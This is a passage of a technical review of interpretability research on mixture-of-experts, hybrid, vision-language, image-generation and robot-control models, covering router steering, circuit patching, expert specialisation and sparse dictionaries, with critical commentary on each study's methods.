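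Researchers can also intervene on the router. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found the expert that most often ranked first at each layer for a chosen group of tokens, then added a constant to those experts' router scores. In one test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they pushed colons in Python type annotations towards the experts typical of colons in clock times. The share of digits in the model's continuation rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% when they promoted random experts. Promoting experts for religion made religious words about seven times as likely as promoting random experts did, but hardly changed the text.

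This kind of steering selects an expert and raises its weight to about 0.96, whereas a top-ranked expert normally has a weight of about 0.42. With the weight set to 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, but at an equal share of one eighth they had no effect. On a second list of religious words, the result at 0.42 was not statistically significant. The choice of expert probably matters, but part of the effect at full strength comes from a weight that the model would rarely use.

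### Attribution graphs and transcoders

Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that when attribution graphs freeze the router's choices, linear estimates can be accurate, but the graphs may be wrong about what an intervention does in the real model, where those choices can change.

The published graphs are preliminary. Shabalin and Piotrowski manually inspected a handful for two Qwen base models, Qwen3-Coder-Next (which uses 10 of 512 experts per token) and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (8 of 256). Influence was concentrated in a few experts. In many layers, one routed expert dominated, and its neurons responded to similar themes. Neurons in the shared expert were also important, but most responded to several unrelated things.

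In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the Gini index of the routed experts' influence averaged 0.92 over 23 prompts. The index is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when a single expert has all of it. It would have averaged 0.62 if each token's influence had been spread evenly over its eight active experts. The top two experts accounted for more than half of the routed experts' influence.

No routed neurons remained in the last five of Gemma's 30 layers after the researchers pruned the graphs to the most influential nodes. Xu and colleagues replaced experts one at a time at layer 25, among others, and measured the effect. Doing the same across the last five layers would help to show whether the routed experts do little there or the graphs underestimate their influence.

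If a transcoder replaces the whole MoE layer, including the router, the routing doesn't need to be frozen. However, the graph then no longer shows what each expert did, and the transcoder has to reproduce the abrupt switches between experts with its own features. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized their Qwen transcoder's features with the neurons' directions, the share of neurons it captured rose from about a quarter to 44%.

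The researchers recommend analysing the neurons of MoE models directly instead. An advantage of these models is that their many neurons can be more specific. The researchers searched for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases. Neurons in Gemma 4 26B-A4B matched 20.1% of the phrases, while neurons in dense models matched almost none. Transcoder features for dense models matched 75.6%.

Tools for full circuit tracing are starting to support MoE models. *circuit-tracer*, a software library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), lists a cross-layer transcoder for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b alongside those for dense Gemma and Llama models. Researchers can therefore produce attribution graphs for at least one MoE model with standard software. No paper appears to have evaluated that transcoder, and the *gpt-oss-20b* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists only SAEs trained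 on the residual stream. An evaluation would need to check how often the transcoder reproduces the model's predictions, and whether its graphs correctly predict the effects of interventions when the real routers can respond to them.

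## Interventions in multimodal models

Researchers designed circuit methods for the transformer, which most vision-language models still use. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* concludes that these methods carry over with moderate adjustments. One of the hardest adjustments is building the corrupted input, because image vectors have no vocabulary from which to pick a replacement. The choice of replacement can determine which circuit an experiment finds.

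### Corrupting an image

The simplest way to corrupt the image input is to add noise. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to every image vector to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. This method assumes that noise only removes information, but a component may also seem important because of how it reacts to the noise itself. The study also needed separate patching code for each of four model families. Some families place image vectors among the text tokens, while others use cross-attention, separate layers in which text positions read from the image.

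A second option is to swap the image for a similar one. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) used pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. The backgrounds also differ, so the method assumes they don't affect the answer. They also edited images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which keeps more of the picture fixed but can add flaws such as extra fingers. In BLIP, an older model with cross-attention, they identified the middle feed-forward layers as important using both swaps and edits, but only the last feed-forward layer using noise. Golovanevsky and colleagues prefer the middle-layer result partly because studies of text models also found middle layers important. That argument is circular if the question is whether text findings transfer, so the agreement between swaps and edits is better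 evidence.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) recolours an object and patches every position at once, because visual information is spread over hundreds of image tokens. This can show that a layer holds the information, but not which token does. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps the recoloured image and changes only whether the model should answer from the picture or from prior knowledge. This avoids corrupting the image, but it can only show how the model chooses between the two sources, not how it recognises the colour.

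*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) showed that different interventions can support opposite conclusions about the same model. The study examined how information gets from the image to the last token, where Qwen3-VL-4B gives its answer. The information could move directly from the image positions to the last token, or it could go through the question's tokens first.

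Three experiments tested whether the last token relies on the question's tokens for information about the image. The first used two images with different answers to the same question and copied the activations at the question's tokens from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the run the activations came from, the last token is relying on the question's tokens. The second replaced the image with noise and copied in the question's activations from a run with the real image. The third blocked the last token from attending to the image.

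| Task and images | Answers that follow the copied question tokens | Accuracy with a noise image | Change when direct route is blocked (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object, drawn shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Naming an object, photographs | 3.3% | 81.9% | +1.4 |
| Relation of two objects, drawn shapes | 98.0% | 100% | 0 |
| Relation of two objects, photographs | 91.4% | 94.9% | −1.5 |
| Position of an object, drawn shapes | 0% | 100% | 0 |
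| Position of an object, photographs | 89.9% | 95.8% | +3.6 |

With paired images, the model named objects almost entirely by the direct route. The noise and blocking tests make that route look unnecessary, because the model can fall back on the question's tokens. Salazar and colleagues conclude that these tests show what a model could do, which may differ from what it normally does. GPT-2's backup name-mover heads cause the same problem, but in this model the backup preserved nearly all of the accuracy.

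The normal route also depends on the image and the prompt. The model read an object's position directly from drawn shapes, but in photographs it read the position through the question's tokens. Naming an object also shifted towards the indirect route when the prompt listed the possible answers. A circuit found with simple drawings may therefore not be the one the model uses for photographs.

### The same question in text and in pictures

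*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) compared the circuits that Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B use when they receive the same information as text and as an image. The five tasks were counting objects, arithmetic, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. For counting, the model is given either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the objects and has to say how many there are of one kind.

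The researchers scored every attention head and feed-forward neuron at each position with a version of attribution patching that averages gradients over five points between two inputs. The corrupted input was another prompt from the same task with a different answer, so the image version used a different picture. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring components that reached a faithfulness of 80%, defined as

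faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D is the logit difference between the right answer and the corrupted prompt's answer, measured with only the circuit intact, with everything ablated, or with the full model. Going by the paper's results for each task, the circuits averaged about 5% of a model's components for text and 13% for images, slightly less than the 7% and 15% given in its main text.

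Nikankin and colleagues split each circuit into three parts: the data (the list or the image), the question, and the last position, where the model produces the answer. They measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number found in at least one of the two circuits, rescaled so that random circuits of the same size score 0% and identical circuits score 100%. They then swapped each part between the text and image circuits and measured faithfulness again.

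| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Faithfulness after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 0% | Falls to the level of a random swap |
| Question | 12% | Stays high |
| Last position | 38% | Stays high |

The paper gives an overall overlap of 18%. This is close to the unweighted average of the three figures, so it is probably not the share of all components that the circuits have in common.

The low overlap for the question is surprising, because its words are nearly the same in both versions. Yet the two sets of components are interchangeable. This supports the weak version of universality within a single model, because the text and image circuits use different components but evidently perform equivalent functions once the model has processed the data. Some of the difference may come from the search, which could pick different members of a redundant group for text and for images. But Nikankin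 and colleagues note that earlier studies of text models found high overlap between circuits for similar tasks, which suggests that the type of input matters too.

The models did better on the text version in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Image activations resembled those of the matching text only in later layers, after other positions had already read from them. The researchers therefore recorded the image activations in a later layer and inserted them into an earlier layer in a second run. This "back-patching" raised accuracy on images by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap between images and text.

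The gains varied widely. The gain was 17.8 points for judging mood in Pixtral but only 0.3 points for factual recall in Qwen2-VL, and without the Pixtral result the average would be 3.7. The researchers also searched hundreds of layer combinations for each model and task and reported the best, which tends to overstate the benefit. To control for the extra computation, they back-patched text activations in the same way, and this helped less in about 79% of cases. Factual recall was an exception in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, where the control did better more than half the time. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, back-patching raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points. The late arrival of text-like representations therefore probably explains only part of the gap.

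### Circuit tracing in Gemma 3

Nikankin and colleagues' circuits consist of heads and neurons, which show where a computation happens but not what it represents. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses transcoder features instead. The researchers trained transcoders for the 34 feed-forward layers of Gemma 3 4B's language model on 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned images and 72,000 examples of questions about images.

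Transcoders trained on this mixture explained more of the layers' output than transcoders trained only on text, especially in the middle layers. However, the researchers tested each kind on its own type of data, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the text-only transcoders would have handled images, which anyone hoping to reuse them would need to know.

Features at image positions are harder to name than features at text positions, where a researcher can read the words that activate a feature. Gemma compresses an image into 256 vectors, so researchers used the encoder's attention maps to estimate which region each vector represents, but the maps sometimes highlighted nothing relevant. For a picture of a sea otter, they added 30 more sea otter images to make the features easier to interpret. The work also takes a lot of compute. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100,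 a data-centre GPU, but collecting examples for its roughly 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours.

In the graphs, features that combine how a thing looks with what it means appear from around layer 20. A picture of Mars first activates a general planet feature, then more specific features, and finally one that responds to both the planet's appearance and its name. The picture also activates features for space shuttles, although it contains none.

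When shown a hand with six fingers, Gemma answered five. In the graph for this answer, the researchers found a path from the visual features of a hand to features for the number five, but no feature for six. The model may therefore have recalled how many fingers hands usually have instead of counting them. Because the graph omits the encoder, it can't show whether the encoder failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model failed to use that information.

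The researchers tested the Mars circuit by suppressing its mid-layer visual features and activating features from a separate graph for Earth. Later features and the output then became Earth-related. This shows that the features can control the output, but they ran the experiment on a version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its feed-forward layers, and the original model might behave differently.

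The researchers also interpreted the features by hand, chose which ones to merge into a single node, and judged the effects of interventions by inspection, without reporting a success rate. The graphs often contained many near-duplicate visual features, which left more to their judgement. They acknowledge that this manual work makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They have shown that circuit tracing can be run on a vision-language model, but not yet how faithful the resulting circuits are.

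### Whether visual features work as separate parts

If circuits were separable parts, a researcher could change two of them together and predict the result from their individual effects. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B with questions about coloured shapes on a grid. Zhou trained an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 21 and selected two sets of features. The "pattern" set responded more to one type of question than to others, and the "global" set responded more to reasoning than to plain captioning. The intervention applied only at image positions:

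new activation = old activation + sum over the set of (s − 1) × feature strength × feature direction

Setting s to 0 removes the features, 1 leaves them alone and 2 doubles them.

Removing the pattern set, less than 0.5% of the dictionary, changed 57% of the model's answers. Removing both sets changed 77%. A small group of features can therefore have a large effect, although a changed answer is not always wrong. The result would be more informative if compared with the effect of removing random features that are equally active.

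Zhou then found that doubling the pattern set raised accuracy on the test questions by 0.4 points, while intervening on both sets lowered it by 1.7 points. The drop recurred in three other models and on four other datasets. On NLVR2, which asks about pairs of photographs, the corresponding changes were +2.5 and −6.3 points. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere because their average directions partly oppose each other (cosine similarity −0.33).

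The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. To give both interventions the same overall size, Zhou set s to 2 for the pattern set and 0.5 for the combined set. By the formula, 0.5 halves the features, so Zhou strengthened the pattern set and weakened the combined set. Weakening useful features should lower accuracy even if the sets never interfere. The code may not have followed the formula exactly, since setting s to 1 at layer 10 should have changed nothing but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Opposing directions also can't have caused the drop by making the combined change smaller, because Zhou had matched the sizes.

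A cleaner test would double each set alone and then both together. Until someone runs it, the result mainly shows that causal importance and separability need different evidence. Removing a set can show that the model depends on it, but not whether later layers process it independently of other features. The effects of Xu, Zhang and colleagues' expert replacements also did not simply add up. A researcher who has validated two circuits separately should therefore test them together before editing both.

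### Image generators

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) extended circuit tracing to FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. FLUX.1 starts with random noise and runs the same network several times, removing some of the noise at each step. In the part of the network that the researchers studied, text and image vectors pass through separate feed-forward layers and exchange information through attention.

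The repeated denoising steps are a new obstacle because typical activations change from one step to the next, so Mazur and colleagues gave each transcoder the step number as an extra input. Without it, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The model also has no next-token score for a graph to explain. Each graph instead explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, not the whole image.

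In a version of FLUX.1 that generates images in four steps, the text supplied 89.9% of the influence in the graphs at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Interventions showed the same shift, as suppressing the text features for a cat removed the cat from 72.2% of images when done during the first two steps and from none when done during the last two. A circuit found at one step may therefore be irrelevant two steps later, even though the weights are the same.

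This study tested its circuits more rigorously than the Gemma study did. Annotators compared images without knowing which intervention had produced them, and the researchers compared features chosen from the graph with features chosen by simpler methods. For example, FLUX.1 tends to paint a "white stop sign" red, so the researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three companion features. Companions from the graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Companions chosen because they were often active at the same time as the red feature produced it in 76.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's companions ruined the object less often, in 13.8% of images compared with 21.7%.

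The graphs are incomplete. For image targets, identified features accounted for 46% of the quantity to be explained, while error terms accounted for 30%. The transcoders covered only 16 of the network's 57 blocks. The researchers found their examples by looking through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the published cases are not a random sample.

### Robot control

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They left the images unchanged and corrupted the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word, reversing a direction, naming an absent object, and deleting the instruction. They then patched activations in the modules that generate movements, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations.

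The output is a continuous movement, so researchers cannot compare the logits of a right and a wrong word. Wulff and Cangelosi instead measured how far the predicted movement was from the original demonstration. This measure is ambiguous when the corruption changes the task. If "left" becomes "right", the predicted movement will differ from the demonstration whether the model follows the new instruction or makes an error. The experiment can therefore show that language influences the movement, but not that the model interprets the language correctly. The researchers also did not execute the predicted movements, so they could not see how an early change would affect later camera images.

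Reversed directions and missing instructions strongly affected both models. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym, which suggests that the model's behavior depends little on whether the named object is in view.

Attribution patching predicted the effects of activation patching well in GR00T (correlation 0.946) but poorly in π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions, it predicted almost no effect in four of π0.5's layers, where activation patching found large effects. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers that follow. Both models generate movements with transformer modules trained in a similar way, so researchers who validate attribution patching on one robot model still need to check it on another, even if the two are similar.

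## What experts and routers respond to

Interventions can show that an expert affects the answers to a set of prompts, as with expert 69 in Qwen3. To find out what the expert does in general, researchers have to examine the many other tokens it processes. If each expert had one recognisable function, they could describe an MoE layer by labelling its 64 or 128 experts, without first training a dictionary of features.

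Studies of released models disagree about how specialized experts are. Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert specializes in a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, or completing the names of chemicals. Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features, so no single label can describe it.

### Cleaner neurons inside experts

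Herbst and colleagues started with neurons. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how few neurons a probe needs to detect a concept. For each neuron j in an expert or a dense feed-forward layer, they computed

a_j = |average activation on tokens with the concept − average activation on tokens without it|

They kept the k neurons with the largest values and trained a linear classifier on those alone. A high score at k = 1 means that one neuron can detect the concept by itself. If the score is low at k = 1 and rises with k, the concept is spread over several neurons, as superposition would predict. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

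F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The study probed six dense and six MoE models for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 20 properties of code, 12 of LaTeX and 10 of plain text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, the researchers trained probes in every layer, and in every expert of the MoE models, and reported the best probe.

Experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while dense layers needed more. OLMoE also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters but seven times as many active per token. Scores rose as routing became sparser. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which activates 25%. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons cleaner, as Chaudhari and colleagues had found in toy models.

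However, the comparison favours the MoE models in two ways. First, each expert's probe used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. The researchers started with 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive examples. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 of 0.95 without using the neurons. In a dense layer, where the split stays even, the same classifier gets 0.67. The paper describes no rebalancing after the router's filtering.

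The search was also much larger in the MoE models, and each expert's score came from fewer tokens. The last column of the table assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly.

| Model | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens per probe |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 312 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 |

Scores from small test sets vary by chance, so picking the highest of thousands tends to select one that was raised by luck. A probe that is right 90% of the time will score at least 96% on about one in 25 test sets of 78 tokens. The paper describes only training and test tokens, so the researchers apparently chose the best expert using the same scores they reported.

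The paper controls for neither problem. It matches models by active parameters and compares OLMoE with OLMo-7B, but these steps only address model size. Both problems get worse as routing becomes sparser, so they could produce the trend across MoE models too. A fairer test would give the dense probes the same filtered tokens, search equal numbers of candidates and pick the best one on separate data.

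Some filtering is unavoidable. An analyst who knows the route can use it to interpret a neuron, but part of the information then comes from the router. The neurons may still really be cleaner in MoE models. Shabalin and Piotrowski's search for neurons that detect two-word phrases also gave better results for an MoE model than for dense ones.

### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then tried to label entire experts. They ranked passages by how much the expert added to the residual stream:

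contribution = routing weight × length of the expert's output vector

A language model read 20 of the 40 passages where each expert's contribution was largest, together with the words the expert promoted, and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. A language model then judged whether the label fitted 10 of the remaining passages and 10 passages from other experts. In the 14 layers tested, from three models, most experts had an F1 above 0.8. One OLMoE expert handled rules in role-playing games, and one Qwen3 expert handled the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

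To check the labels, the researchers wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should run at "the" and promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. Only eight experts run at a time, so this mostly shows that the router selected the right expert. The router would select it 12.5% of the time by chance, so the labels have predictive value.

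The control is less informative. On sentences written for other experts, the router left out the labelled expert 80% of the time, which is less often than it would leave out a randomly chosen expert (87.5%). The paper calls this test causal, but the researchers only measured contributions to the output and did not remove any expert.

The researchers also compared the words each expert promoted with its layer's average, sorting the vocabulary into groups that ranged from 10 broad ones to 5,000 narrow ones. In late layers, experts differed from the average much more on the narrow groups, which the researchers take as evidence that experts do narrow tasks. But an expert that promotes several unrelated kinds of word would show the same pattern. For example, one of the paper's failed labels said that an OLMoE expert completes abbreviations such as "i.e.", which fitted 11 of the 20 passages. The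 same expert also completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "Answers" and "jungle".

### Many unrelated features per expert

Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert should handle a mix of unrelated topics and constructions. An expert has to handle several because text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts. One reason they give for combining unrelated ones is that, in the toy models of superposition, interference was low between features that rarely occur together. It is therefore efficient for one expert to handle both medical conditions and electronic components.

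The other reason is load balancing. During training, developers usually add a penalty when some experts receive many more tokens than others. If the penalty applies to a small batch about a single topic, the router has to spread that topic over all the experts. This argument is weaker when the penalty averages over tokens from many topics. OLMoE's batches contain 4 million tokens, but the penalty can average over fewer tokens than the whole batch.

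To test their hypothesis, the researchers used SAE features as stand-ins for narrow topics. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raised its router score above the level needed for selection, and kept the 20 features that helped most. They then had a language model describe each feature and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. If they were a random selection, they should occupy about 16.6:

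50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The average was 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. This is strong evidence against each expert handling one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against each handling a broad domain, since medicine alone could fill separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. The chance figure assumes clusters of equal size and would be lower if their sizes varied, so the features may be closer to a random selection than they appear. The test also doesn't measure how many tokens each feature accounts for, so an expert with 90% of its tokens on one topic could get the same count as one with its tokens spread evenly across topics.

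Most experts in gpt-oss-20b received tokens from each of 16 sources of text, including scientific papers, code and legal documents, at close to that source's share of the whole collection. A few received a far higher proportion of code or scientific text. One expert in the middle of the model responded to code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and words for injuries and electronic components.

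The researchers' method, RouterInterp, turns such lists into descriptions. For each of an expert's top 45 features, a language model receives passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router doesn't select the expert. The model then writes one description that covers all the features. A second language model uses the description to predict which new passages contain tokens that the router sends to that expert. The table gives the resulting F1 scores.

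| Description of the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Part of RouterInterp's advantage comes from having a language model write the description. When the model was given ordinary passages instead of passages grouped by feature, it still reached 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. Even with the features, only about half of the passages that RouterInterp's descriptions picked out for a gpt-oss-20b expert contained tokens routed to that expert.

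Herbst and colleagues' method scored far lower in Lasy and colleagues' evaluation than the 0.8 in its original paper, mainly because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative passages, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative passages, close to the real share of tokens an expert receives, so the same strategy would have scored 0.26. Their scorer was also stricter about what counted as a match.

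The choice of passages probably also matters. Herbst and colleagues drew each expert's examples from 2 million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000. They took the passages for both writing and testing the label from the 40 where the expert contributed most, so a label can be accurate for those passages but miss most of what the expert does.

### Whether both can be right

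Lasy and colleagues point out that the claims about neurons and routing are compatible. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so one can respond only to injuries and another only to electronic components. Suppose the expert receives 40 tokens about injuries, 30 about electronics and 30 brand names. The injury neuron is a perfect probe for injuries. But if the whole expert is labeled "injuries", the label covers only 40 of the 100 tokens, so its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is at most 0.57.

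Herbst and colleagues wrongly infer that an expert must be a coherent unit because its neurons are clean and the router sends it related tokens. Lasy and colleagues' results contradict the assumption about the router. The labels may still describe what an expert does when it contributes most, which would help researchers find candidates for intervention. Researchers could test this by scoring the same labels separately on passages where the expert's contribution is large, medium or small.

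The two views could be closer than they seem if experts group tokens by the operation they need. For example, tokens about unrelated topics might all require the model to finish a word, and an analyst looking only at topics would miss what they share. Lasy and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

### What a router's direction reveals

A router gives each expert a direction and scores a token by how far the token's vector points that way. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, and they confirmed this in five models. Their plots show that very different vectors often got similar scores too, so similarity between vectors is not necessary to explain similar use of experts, although they describe it as both necessary and sufficient. With a router direction of (1, 0),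 for example, the vectors (5, 4) and (5, −4) both score 5. An expert can therefore receive unrelated inputs even though its router is a simple linear map. Specialisation also depends on the directions the router learns, whereas the paper attributes it to how the model represents tokens and not to the routing mechanism.

The observed routing patterns were hard to interpret. The experts that different models used for the same mathematics question overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes another obstacle, a "standing committee" of experts that serves every domain.

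Even so, the router's direction says something about what its expert computes. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain why. When a token with vector x reaches an expert during training, the language-modelling loss gives

change in the expert's router direction = c × x

change in the input weights of neuron j = d_j × x

The numbers c and d_j differ and can be negative, but x is the same. The router direction and the neurons are therefore built from the same tokens, so a token with a high router score should also produce a strong response inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues found this pattern in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

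They also removed the part of each selected expert's input that lay along its router direction, while keeping the selection and weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median control direction did. The experts therefore use some of the same information that the router uses to select them. But each neuron has its own d_j for every token, so neurons in an expert selected by a single router direction can still respond to different things.

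Load balancing changes this geometry. Ahrac and colleagues trained two 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in how they kept experts evenly busy. Across the three layers measured, the average cosine similarity between router directions was 0.57 to 0.63 in the model trained with the usual load-balancing penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 in the other. They conclude that the penalty breaks the link between routers and experts.

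That conclusion is too strong. Adding the same vector to every router direction makes the directions more similar, but it changes all of a token's scores by the same amount and leaves the choice of experts unchanged. OLMoE's developers also trained it with such a penalty, and Ahrac and colleagues still found the link in that model.

They then replaced the learned router with a running average of the token vectors each expert had received, and sent new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 2.6% higher than with the best learned router. Much of what a router learns may therefore be a summary of each expert's past tokens, though the result comes from one model design. The averages did worst on rare words, so learned routers evidently use more than this summary.

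### Routes across several layers

A sequence of experts may be easier to describe than a single expert. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) recorded the top-ranked expert for each token in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, then grouped tokens that had the same sequence. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages.

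Routes sort tokens much more finely than a single layer can. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 3.5 × 10¹³ possible routes through nine layers, and the study used about 10 million tokens. Narrow groups are more likely to be coherent, so coherent routes do not show that the individual experts along them have clear roles. There are also far too many routes for an analyst to label one by one.

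Ye and colleagues split each token's vector into a part that can affect the router's scores and a part that cannot, then clustered tokens using each part separately. In samples of 10 tokens per cluster, clusters based on the first part contained 4.3 different tokens on average. Those based on the second contained 1.1, since they mostly grouped repetitions of the same token. In the middle layers, routing therefore seems to depend more on a token's role in its context than on the token itself. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives a similar small example, in which the word "bank" went to largely different experts in a river context and a financial one.

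Ye and colleagues' results also show a weakness of probing. A probe on the part that the router cannot read still predicted the router's top choice about 67% of the time. That part has no influence on the choice, so the probe must have relied on correlations with the part that does.

### Building dictionaries and models around experts

An expert can be a useful unit of analysis even if it has no single meaning. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features, available to describe the expert's output whenever the router selects that expert. The dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1% for dictionaries that had the same total number of features but were assigned by an expert's rank in the router's scores instead of its identity. Shuffling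 which expert used which dictionary lowered the figure to 38.7%.

Part of the gain comes from the fact that each expert can write to at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran narrows down the possible outputs before any training. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much this contributes, or whether people can interpret the features. Labelling the features in each dictionary would directly test whether experts serve many unrelated topics.

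Developers could also design experts to be easier to interpret. Lasy and colleagues cite Monet, an MoE design in which routing became more interpretable with a much larger number of experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much of the output each expert can change. In a standard MoE layer, every selected expert can change every number in the layer's output. In this design, each of 768 experts reads the whole input but controls only one of the 768 output numbers, and the router selects 38 experts per token.

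They measured how readable each output number was by having a language model describe it from passages where it was high, then score the description on other passages. To penalise vague descriptions, they also scored one written for a different output number:

specificity = (score with its own description − score with another's) / (1 − score with another's)

If the right description scores 0.6 and the borrowed one 0.2, specificity is 0.5. Specificity averaged 0.523 for the new design, 0.375 for a dense model and 0.268 for a standard MoE model. In the standard MoE model, randomly rotated directions scored 0.289, so the individual output numbers were no more readable than arbitrary directions. Herbst and colleagues probed neurons inside experts, before the layer adds the experts' outputs together, so this result does not contradict theirs.

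A test with 32 known causes supports the idea that separate outputs explain the difference. The standard MoE model and the new design predicted equally well, and their choices of experts carried about the same amount of information about the cause. But the new design concentrated information about each cause in fewer output numbers. In the language models, the new design's outputs may also be easier to describe just because at most 38 of them are active at once. A dense layer that kept only its 38 largest outputs would be a useful control.

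The new design predicted text slightly better than a dense model with similar computation per token, with a loss of 2.417 nats against 2.452. The standard MoE model reached 2.22 nats with 3.3% more computation and a third more parameters. Mankash and colleagues trained two models of each type, with at most 364 million parameters, and measured readability in one of each. A developer who adopted the design at that size would give up most of the standard MoE model's advantage over the dense model in prediction.

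## Sparse dictionaries and probes on large released models

Researchers who can't label whole experts can instead train a sparse dictionary on the residual stream, which MoE and hybrid models share with dense transformers. They have done this for several large models in use, but have mostly tested whether the features are useful, for example for steering a model or classifying text. A feature can pass these tests even if nobody knows how the model computes it.

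### Dictionaries for seven Qwen models

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026. The team used the same procedure to train two dictionaries for every layer of seven models, 544 in total. Four of the models are hybrids, but the paper never mentions their linear attention.

| Model | Architecture | Layers | Features per dictionary | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
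| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense transformer | 28 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense transformer | 36 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Hybrid | 24 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hybrid | 32 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hybrid | 64 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE transformer | 48 | 32K | 50 |
| | | | 128K | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE hybrid | 40 | 32K | 50 |
| | | | 128K | 100 |

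Most of the dictionaries have 16 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. For the two MoE models, the team added dictionaries with 64 times as many, to capture finer distinctions. The wider dictionaries also allow twice as many active features per token, so either change could explain any difference between them and the narrower ones.

The team filtered out extremely large activations to keep training stable. These were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. Qwen3.5 needed less filtering, which is a little surprising because Su and colleagues found such outliers in hybrids too. The gate on Qwen3.5's attention layers may be part of the reason, since this kind of gate can greatly reduce attention to the first token. The dictionaries never learned to describe the activations the team removed.

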